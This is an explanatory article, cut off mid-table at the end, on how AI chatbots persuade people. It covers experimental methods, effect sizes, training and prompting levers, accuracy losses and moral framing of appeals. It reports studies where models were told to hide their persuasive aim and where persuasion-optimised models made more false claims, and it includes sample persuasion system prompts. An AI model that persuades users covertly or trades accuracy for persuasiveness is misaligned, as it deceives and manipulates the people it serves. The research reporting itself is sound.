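# How AI Systems Persuade People: Moral Framing, Covert Influence and Safeguards

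## Persuasion and how its effects are measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe, favour or do. A health service might use it to help smokers quit, a campaign to win votes, and a fraudster to steal money. Researchers first studied short AI-written messages, then live conversations. The effects can be large. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots talk with British adults about real petitions for an average of about seven minutes. The share who signed was higher than among people who chatted about something unrelated, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

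It is less clear why such conversations work. Appeals to an act's good consequences may affect people differently from appeals to duty, some people may be easier to persuade than others, and people may sometimes be influenced without noticing. How persuasion is defined also matters, because a message can change someone's opinion without changing their behavior.

### What counts as persuasion

Persuading people means changing what they believe, favour or do by communicating with them, without force or payment. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) uses a narrower definition from Daniel O'Keefe, in which persuasion is "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication" while the other person keeps some freedom.

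On that definition, a chatbot that argues but influences nobody has only attempted persuasion. The freedom condition excludes threats, and McKenna also uses it to distinguish persuasion from indoctrination and manipulation. The intention condition is harder to apply to a language model because people disagree about whether it intends anything, though a person who instructs it to win signatures clearly does. The broader definition doesn't require intention, so researchers can measure a model's influence without settling that question.

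Most participants in this research are paid. In the petition experiments, people received about £12 an hour for taking part, whether or not they signed.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, though accounts of it differ. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. McKenna gives an example that doesn't fit this distinction neatly. A historian claims to present the plain facts about a favourite figure and states only true ones, but picks those that flatter. McKenna calls this manipulative. A chatbot that lists twenty accurate facts for one side of a dispute and none for the other is doing much the same thing. An experiment can measure the shift in opinion whether or not the influence was manipulative,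 so a large effect is not evidence that the persuasion was fair.

### Belief, attitude, intention and act

One of the petitions in the 2026 experiments was "End suffering for mother pigs", from the charity Compassion in World Farming. A message about the petition could change any of four things.

A belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that farms keep sows in narrow crates. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, usually measured on a rating scale. McKenna notes that attitudes rest partly on beliefs but also on feelings and past behaviour. A photograph of a crated sow may therefore shift someone's attitude without teaching them a new fact. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) defines an intention as a self-instruction to perform a particular action, such as "I'll sign that tonight." Survey questions about intentions measure willingness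 to act, while the act in this example is the signature itself. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a signature only when a participant had gone to a separate website, typed a first name, last name and email address, agreed to receive the organisation's emails and clicked the button.

Any of the four can change without the others. Someone may accept every claim about crates and still think that cheap pork matters more. A person who has cared about farm animals for decades may sign today only because nobody had asked before, so what they do changes but their attitude does not.

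Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* that, by the late 1960s, so many studies had found weak links between attitudes and conduct that some researchers wanted to abandon the concept of attitude. They argue that the early studies compared general attitudes with specific acts. A general attitude, such as concern for animals, predicts a broad pattern of acts but predicts any single act poorly. A person's attitude towards signing a particular petition better predicts whether they will sign it, and on many accounts their intention to sign is closer still to the act. Yet people often fail to act on their intentions. Sheeran and Webb attribute most of this gap to "inclined abstainers", who intend to act but do not.

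Election research has a similar split. In a 2024 experiment with over 2,300 Americans, described in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, chatbots moved people towards the candidate they opposed, but few changed how they planned to vote. Kamala Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points out of 100 towards Trump, and Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris one moved about 2.3 points towards Harris.

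### How a language model comes to argue a case

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the conversation so far. It selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers train the model further so that it tends to follow instructions. An operator, meaning whoever puts the model to use, can then write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user normally never sees. Since the probability of each token depends on the text before it, a single line in the system prompt can shift every reply towards advocacy. The plainest prompt tested in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was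 "Be as persuasive as you can". In the petition experiments, the system prompt instructed the model to get the participant to sign without revealing that aim, while a different prompt had the same kind of model chat harmlessly about recycling.

### The standard experiment

Much of the best evidence comes from survey experiments. In these, researchers randomly assign respondents to different conditions and compare their answers, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains.

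1. Researchers recruit adults through an online panel and ask each of them to rate the petition, say from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).
2. A computer assigns each person at random to the treatment group or the control group.
3. People in the treatment group chat with a model that has instructions to persuade them, or in some studies read a message it has written. People in the control group chat with a model about something neutral. Hackenburg and colleagues used fluoride, recycling, antibiotics and artificial sweeteners.
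4. Everyone rates the petition again and gets the chance to sign it.
5. Researchers tell the participants what the study was about, and compare the two groups.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything that came before the chat, such as age, politics and attitudes toward pigs. Any later difference between them must come from the conversation or from chance. A control group is needed because some people would have signed anyway, and because ratings can drift when someone answers the same question twice. The control group also chats with an AI, on the same screen, so that any effect of simply talking to an AI is the same in both groups.

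The same experimental design can be used to compare persuaders. In the experiments behind *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), each participant chatted with an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that discussed a neutral topic, and did not know whether the partner was a person. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that the human persuaders could not use text from a chatbot.

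The first rating lets researchers account for each person's starting view, which makes the estimates more precise. But it could also distort them if people who have just answered "3" feel bound to repeat it. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss this worry. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* is more cautious, noting that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised survey-takers. Many AI persuasion studies use the same kind of sample.

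### Reading the results

In a hypothetical experiment with 1,000 people in each group, 20% of the control group and 32% of the treated group sign. The effect is 12 percentage points, the difference between the two shares. This is also a 60% increase, since 12 is 60% of 20, which is equally accurate but sounds far more dramatic. Percentage points are the safer unit because they directly give the number of extra signatures, 12 for every 100 people treated.

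"Percentage points" can also describe movement on an attitude scale, which can mislead. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, and reported the average shift in percentage points. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a fifth of the people moved by 50 and the rest not at all. It does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Simon likens a shift of about that size to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

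Ratings on different scales need a common unit. Suppose that in the invented experiment the treated group's rating of the petition rises by 0.4 points more than the controls' rating, on the 7-point scale, and that the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread around their average, is 1.25. The standardized effect is the difference divided by the spread:

0.4 ÷ 1.25 = 0.32

So the conversation moved the average rating by about a third of a standard deviation. That figure depends on how much opinions vary in the sample as well as on the message. With a standard deviation of 2, the same 0.4-point shift would have been an effect of 0.2. In the second petition experiment, the effect on support was 0.15 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 1.25, as in the invented example, that would be less than a fifth of a point on a 7-point scale. Signing rose by 19.7 percentage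 points in the same experiment.

Standardized effects also let researchers compare changes in intentions with changes in behaviour. Ajzen and colleagues cite a review of 47 experiments that successfully changed people's intentions. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. A study that measures only willingness to act will probably overstate the effect on what people do.

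Chance affects any estimate, and a confidence interval indicates how much. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval using a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. For the invented experiment, the interval runs from about 8 to 16 points. With 50 people in each group instead of 1,000, the same 12-point difference would have an interval from about −5 to 29. That range includes zero, so the data would be compatible with no effect or a very large one. Even when an interval excludes zero, the effect can be trivial. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models personal information about the people they were talking to, persuasion rose by 0.43 points out of 100, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain is probably real but tiny.

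Leaving out people who were assigned to receive a message but never got it can bias the measured effect. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 treated people close the chat window at once but still finish the survey, and that 40 of them sign. Excluding them raises the signing rate to 280 out of 750, or 37%, and the apparent effect from 12 points to 17. But people who stay for a chat about pigs probably liked pigs more to begin with, and the control group still includes people who would have closed the chat. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by comparing everyone assigned to each group, whether or not the message reached them. It also gives a campaign the figure it needs, which is the effect across everyone it invites. If only one in ten of those people opens the chat, and the chat adds 12 points among those who do, that effect is 1.2 points.

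Real studies fall slightly short of this standard because some people leave before giving a final answer. In the first petition experiment, 339 of 8,412 participants (4%) did so, too few to explain the 12.8-point effect. If each group had lost 4%, and every missing person in the treatment group had declined to sign while every missing control had signed, the effect would still have been about 8 points. In the 2025 experiments, where drop-out differed somewhat between conditions, the main findings held when the researchers re-ran the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

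### Limits of the design

Participants in these studies are paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues call this "captive attention" and doubt that anyone could easily get the same engagement outside a paid survey. Pay doesn't fully explain the engagement, since participants in the 2025 experiments could collect their fee after two turns of conversation but continued for seven on average. Still, they had already agreed to take part, and Simon considers getting people's attention the hard part of persuasion. These experiments measure the effect of a conversation once it is under way, but not how many such conversations would happen in ordinary use.

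Participants may also distort their behaviour in a misguided attempt to confirm a study's hypothesis (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*). Persuasion studies seem vulnerable to this because anyone who has just heard a seven-minute case for a petition can guess which way the researchers expect the second rating to move. Participants in the control group, who chatted about recycling, have far fewer clues.

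The evidence on demand effects is mostly reassuring. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five earlier designs with over 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers hoped to find. The results did not change, even when participants were offered money for giving the expected answer. Gaurav Sood raised a good objection in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren’t paying attention* (2019), which is that many participants may never have taken in the hypothesis, and so could not have acted on it. Telling people the hypothesis often raised the share who could identify it by 10 percentage points or less. Someone who has just had a long conversation on a single theme is probably more aware of what is being tested. de Quidt and colleagues, reviewing the later evidence, judge the likely impact of demand effects to be limited. Measuring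 a real act should also help, since people are less likely to give a campaign their name and email address out of politeness than to tick a higher number.

Finally, most studies take the second rating minutes after the conversation ends, and effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with the model GPT-4o remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4. The shifts in the American election experiment were also weaker after a month, though Science News reports that they were still detectable. Fading matters less when the goal is a signature, which stands once given, than when it is a vote, because the change must then last until polling day.

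## How AI systems are made persuasive

By late 2022, researchers were testing whether language models could change political opinions, using models far weaker than today's. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments that November and December with 4,829 Americans. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 write short messages in favour of policies such as a public smoking ban, an assault weapons ban or a carbon tax. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading one message.

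The messages raised support by about 2 to 4 points compared with a neutral text. Messages by ordinary people did about as well. On the smoking ban, the models' messages added 3.6 points and the human ones 3.4. In another condition, people picked the best of five messages from the model. This may have added about one more point, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Few readers suspected that a machine had written the messages. In the assault weapons experiment, 94% of those who read a model's message thought a human had written it.

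Besides prompting a model for a short text, someone building a persuasive system can now use a larger model, train it further, give it a strategy, tell it about the person and let it hold a conversation. The 2025 levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested all of these. In more than 91,000 conversations, 19 models tried to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. The effects below are in points on the study's 0–100 agreement scale.

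### Model size

Developers enlarge a model by giving it more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and more text to learn from, both of which require more computation. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation used in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text. By outside estimates, pretraining the largest model in the study, xAI's Grok-3, took roughly 60,000 times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

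Companies also finish their models in different ways, which makes size hard to isolate. The researchers therefore took a set of openly available models and gave them all the same further training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points. Across all the models the figure was 1.59, which gives a simple rule:

added persuasion ≈ 1.59 × log₁₀(increase in computation)

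A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so it should add about 3.2 points. The largest models of early 2025 already moved people's views by about 10.6 points.

Among the commercial models, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both thought to be much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted them by 8.6. In a direct comparison, the newer version of GPT-4o beat the older one by 3.5 points, slightly more than the rule predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers attribute this gap to the training OpenAI did after pretraining, though only OpenAI knows exactly what it changed.

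### Training a model to persuade

Developers can use post-training, which is any training after pretraining, specifically to make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods on open models from Meta's Llama family. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment so that new replies would resemble the successful ones. This added 0.26 points, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

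The other method used a second model as a judge, known as a reward model:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations with known effects on people's opinions, and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict that effect from the conversation so far.
2. In each new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 possible replies at every turn.
3. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

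This automates the choice among five messages that people made in the study by Bai and colleagues. It added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. It also raised the small Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

A model that size can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could operate a strong persuader that no AI company controls. Building one is harder. The researchers used OpenAI's own service to train their reward model on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. But once somebody has trained such a reward model, others could copy it.

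On commercial models, the same method added only 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models draft very similar replies, which leaves the judge less to choose from. They also think their method understates what is possible, because the reward model compared only replies written under the same strategy.

### Instructions and the number of facts

A better prompt can make a model more persuasive at almost no cost. The levers study randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others asked for storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from values the listener already holds) or deep canvassing (asking about the person's experiences and listening without judgement). The most effective prompt, which asked for facts and evidence, moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for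 the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing were less persuasive than the basic prompt.

The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation with the information prompt, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight strategies, its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

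That doesn't prove that the facts made the model more persuasive. The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and a model told to use evidence may also write in a more orderly or confident way.

An AI seems to gain little persuasiveness by impersonating a supporter of the reader's political party. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had GPT-4 write messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and election rigging for 4,955 Americans. Some messages used the language and beliefs of the reader's own party. On average, these were 1.2 points more persuasive than ordinary GPT-4 messages when they argued for a position and 1.3 points less when they argued against one, and chance could explain both differences. The impersonation may have been poor, since readers correctly identified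 the intended party only 46% of the time.

### Tailoring to the person

A persuader can also give the model information about the person it is talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues put people's starting opinions and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal details such as age and political party, and gave those details to the reward model. This increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, on a baseline of 8.5, and none of the three methods added more than one point.

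In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues found no gain from tailoring messages to the reader. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's opinion, or for either side if the participant was neutral. Some people read a generic message, while others read one that GPT-4 had written using their age, religion, income, party and other details. Persuasion typically moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored messages did no better than the generic ones. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they would have missed a gain of 0.43 points, and the two studies' findings on tailoring are compatible.

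Many researchers expected tailoring to have a larger effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) write that most scholars accept the power of microtargeting, meaning messages fitted to an individual or small group, and that language models may remove the labour that has limited it. But tailoring only helps if people respond differently to the same argument. If a good case for a carbon tax moves a young socialist and an elderly conservative by about the same amount, knowing which of them is reading is not much use. Argyle and colleagues leave open the possibility that tailoring to some harder-to-obtain fact about a person would make more difference than tailoring to demographics and party.

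### Conversation or a single message

The two studies conflict on whether a conversation persuades people more than a written message. In the levers study, talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written. With GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more. Argyle and colleagues, however, found that a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case was no more persuasive than a single generic message, and their samples were large enough to detect a three-point difference.

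The number of turns is an unlikely explanation, since people in the levers study averaged only seven. The content of the turns may matter more. Argyle and colleagues intended the core arguments to be much the same in all their conditions, and found that they were. Their participants also spent at most a few minutes on the exchange, while those in the levers study averaged nine. If conversation persuades mainly by letting a model present more facts, a short chat built around the same argument as the message should add little.

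Another of their conditions fits this account. In a "motivational interview", GPT-4 asked questions to help people talk themselves into the other view, and was instructed not to introduce new arguments. This was often the least effective approach. But the studies also differ in country, topics and models, so the explanation is plausible rather than established.

### What happens to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset of the claims. Of all the claims, 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

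The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version compared with August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The information prompt also reduced accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Newer and larger models were not reliably more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

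False claims do not seem to make AI systems more persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The rise was small, so this is weak evidence, but the wider data show the same pattern. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. David Rand, one of the study's authors, told Science News that lies aren't "more compelling than truth". A model that has to keep making factual claims may run out of accurate ones.

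The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, prompt, training and personal information. They used part of the data to pick the best combinations and the rest to measure them, so that lucky results would not inflate the estimate. Such a system would move people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for a typical condition. Among people who disagreed at the start, it would move them by 26.1 points. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them, almost seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the typical condition.

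### Experiments with voters

Attitudes to candidates may be harder to shift than opinions on policies people rarely think about. The American election experiment described earlier was one of several that Lin and colleagues published in 2025. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the other person's views. People who already supported the candidate the model promoted became slightly more favourable, and opponents shifted further in the candidate's favour.

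Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes, rather than the 2.3 points given earlier. Both figures are modest, but Rand, who also worked on these experiments, told Scientific American that the effect was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

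Instructing the models to be fact-based did not keep the conversations accurate. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false statements than those arguing for their opponents.

### Comparisons with human persuaders

Early evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises Huang and Wang's review of 121 experiments. The review found no difference between AI and people in their effects on attitudes or behaviour, though AI was less effective at changing intentions.

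*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) looked only at language models and combined the results of seven studies into one estimate. The studies, which included the one by Bai and colleagues, had 17,422 participants in total, and the search for them ended in May 2025. Of the 12 comparisons drawn from these studies, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four used GPT-4 and three used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

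The results behind that average varied widely, and chance does not explain about three quarters of the variation. After adjusting for the model and topic, the researchers found that AI compared better with humans in conversations than in single messages, but they warn that 12 results are too few for this analysis. Most of the comparisons involved old models or single messages, so the average is weak evidence of how persuasive a newer model would be in a long conversation.

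However, one of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), had already found Claude 3.5 Sonnet more persuasive than humans who earned money for succeeding. Participants took an online quiz for a reward while a partner, either Claude or a human, argued for a particular answer. Claude persuaded them more often whether the answer was right or wrong, but its effect weakened over repeated interactions, while the humans' did not.

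*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a much tougher test, run from October 2025 to May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three experiments on political attitudes, they were given the information prompt that had worked best in the levers study. The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

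| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in attitude, compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
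| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its prompt. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any moment. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

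The researchers estimated the persuasiveness of each human in the first two experiments, and even the best, a coached debater, was four points below the AI average. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans.

### Speed, length and the volume of information

The human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested how much these differences mattered by slowing some of the models to an average of 92 seconds per reply and limiting their messages to human length.

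Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers set a new target each day:

next target = (51 − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here 51 is the intended average in words, p is the share of conversations already collected and M is the model's average message length so far. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target would be (51 − 24) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. A model that overshot early therefore wrote shorter messages later.

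With these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The conversations had as many turns as before, so a loss of attention doesn't explain the drop. But the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. On 100-point scales, people rated the slower AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7 points, and it seemed more human than before.

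This is better evidence for the information account than the levers study, because the researchers deliberately restricted how much the model could say. But the restriction changed length, speed and claims together, so it cannot separate their effects. Statistical comparisons help a little, since the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. After accounting for claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. They found no support for Schoenegger and colleagues' rival explanation that models persuade better by expressing more conviction, as the AI in this contest used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

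It is still unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without judging each one. This last possibility is the most worrying, and some results are consistent with it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false.

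### Real donations

The final experiment in the contest measured behaviour instead of opinion. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants texted with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, or discussed a neutral topic with an AI. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, because dense factual argument had worked less well for political action in the petition research.

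Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence. With Claude, the share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher, and those who donated gave more. People also rated Claude higher on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, from stirring emotion to helping them plan a donation. They may have rated it higher on every technique partly because they felt convinced overall.

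These results show that AI can beat professional canvassers at getting people to donate money, but the sum was small and participants had only just received it. The canvassers also worked in text, so they could not use their voices or faces. This experiment did not include a slowed-down AI, so it doesn't show whether the volume of information mattered for donations as it did for attitudes.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations in the attitude experiments and about four and a half months after those in the donation experiment. Among the participants from the attitude experiments who replied, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus and the same choice as before, and neither Claude nor the canvassers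 had a detectable effect on what they gave.

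## What makes an appeal outcome-based or duty-based

In the donation experiment, Claude's instructions were to explain what individual donations achieve. That is an outcome-based appeal, because the reason for giving is the good the money will do. A canvasser asking for the same pound could instead argue that people with money to spare owe something to children who have none, which would be a duty-based appeal. The two appeals differ only in their moral framing, the kind of moral reason they give.

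Philosophers call outcome-based reasoning consequentialist and duty-based reasoning deontological. Bos, Drupp and colleagues (2020) tested both on Germans at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in *Moral Suasion and the Private Provision of Public Goods*. They define consequentialist ethics as judging an act by its expected outcome, and deontological ethics as concerning the duty to do what is right regardless of outcomes. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) also counts rights and prohibitions as deontological, and warns that the distinction doesn't cover every moral judgement. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash. Outcome-based reasoning favours whatever causes the fewest casualties, while duty-based reasoning might require the car to follow a rule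 such as never intentionally sacrificing a pedestrian, even if more people die.

Most appeals can be classified by asking whether they would still give a reason to act if everyone knew in advance that the promised result would not occur. If they would not, they are outcome-based. The test specifies that everyone knows in advance because consequentialists judge actions by their expected outcomes. On their view, someone who gives to a well-run charity has acted well even if the lorry carrying the food then crashes.

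### One request in three versions

Suppose a health service wants people to join an organ donor register. It could write:

- **Outcome appeal:** "Joining the register is the right thing to do, because your organs could keep several people alive who would otherwise die waiting."
- **Duty appeal:** "Joining the register is the right thing to do, because anyone who would accept an organ owes others the same willingness to give one."
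- **Bare command:** "You should join the register."

The outcome appeal gives no reason to join to a reader whose illness makes their organs unusable. The duty appeal still does, because their duty is to be willing to give, whether or not a surgeon ever uses the organs. The bare command offers no reason, so this test does not apply to it. Researchers can still use it in experiments to measure how much asking achieves without any argument. *Moral suasion and charitable giving* (Balafoutas and Rezaei, 2022) included one ("You should donate to UNICEF") among its donation messages for this purpose.

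An operator could get a chatbot to make either appeal with a short system prompt. For the outcome version:

> Persuade the user to join the organ donor register. Argue only from results: what joining could do for patients and their families, and how much good it would do overall. Do not mention duties, rights or fairness, or what joining might show about the user's character.

And for the duty version:

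> Persuade the user to join the organ donor register. Argue only from obligation, on the grounds that anyone who would accept an organ owes others the same willingness to give one. Do not mention lives saved, any other benefit, or the user's character.

Without the prohibitions, a model will tend to use every good argument available, and the two chatbots will sound alike.

Either side of a dispute can use either kind of reason. For example, "Nobody may take a person's organs without consent" is a duty-based argument against compulsory donation. Lyu and colleagues had Americans discuss moral dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued from duty. The participants' judgements became more duty-based, and this shift was associated with lower support for a proposal to make donation after death compulsory.

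### Appeals of other kinds

Virtue appeals and social norm appeals can survive the test without being duty-based. A virtue appeal rests on the kind of person the act would show someone to be. In the UNICEF experiment, the virtue message was that "a good and virtuous person would show generosity". A social norm appeal, such as "most of your neighbours have joined", only reports what other people do or approve of. It becomes duty-based if it adds an obligation, for example that the neighbours have done their share and you owe yours.

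An appeal to practical self-interest depends entirely on a result, as an outcome-based appeal does, but it isn't a moral appeal because the benefit goes to the listener. An example would be "join now and you'll move up the list" in a country that gave registered donors priority for transplants. Balafoutas and Rezaei did write a moral version of self-interest, telling people to keep the money because it is "everyone's responsibility to look after themselves". This is ethical egoism, the theory that a person's only moral responsibility is their own well-being.

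Emotion and storytelling are ways of delivering a reason, and can go with any of these. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), GPT-3.5 argued to Americans that people should be free to buy and sell kidneys, using one of four styles: utilitarian, deontological, emotional or narrative. A typical emotional reply asked the reader to imagine waiting for a transplant that may never come. A typical story followed Leila, a woman with kidney failure in a mountain village, whose life a legal market might have saved. Both argue from saving lives, so by the test they are outcome-based, though the study treated them as separate styles. A story about a man who gives his brother a kidney because he promised to would be duty-based.

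The levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues had separate prompts for storytelling, social norms and moral reframing, but none that limited the model to outcome-based or duty-based reasons, so it doesn't show which kind of reason works better.

### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position from the audience's own values, usually to persuade people who would otherwise oppose it. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) give the example of defending same-sex marriage to American conservatives by appealing to family values and national cohesion. A speaker might also present high military spending to liberals as a route to social equality.

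Researchers usually sort these values using Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgement to five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives give the other three more weight than liberals do. In one experiment that Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla describe, environmental messages about contamination and the need to purify nature brought conservatives' environmental attitudes level with liberals'.

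Reframing is a matter of fit between a message and its audience, so the same text can be reframed for one reader and ordinary for another. Whether an appeal is outcome-based or duty-based depends only on the argument. An operator can therefore choose the value and the kind of reason separately:

| Value the audience holds | Outcome-based version | Duty-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Your organs could spare several families a death | We must not turn away from someone who is suffering |
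| Fairness | With more donors, fewer patients would miss out because of where they live | Anyone who would accept an organ owes others the same willingness |
| Loyalty | Your organs could keep your fellow citizens alive | We owe it to our fellow citizens to stand by them |

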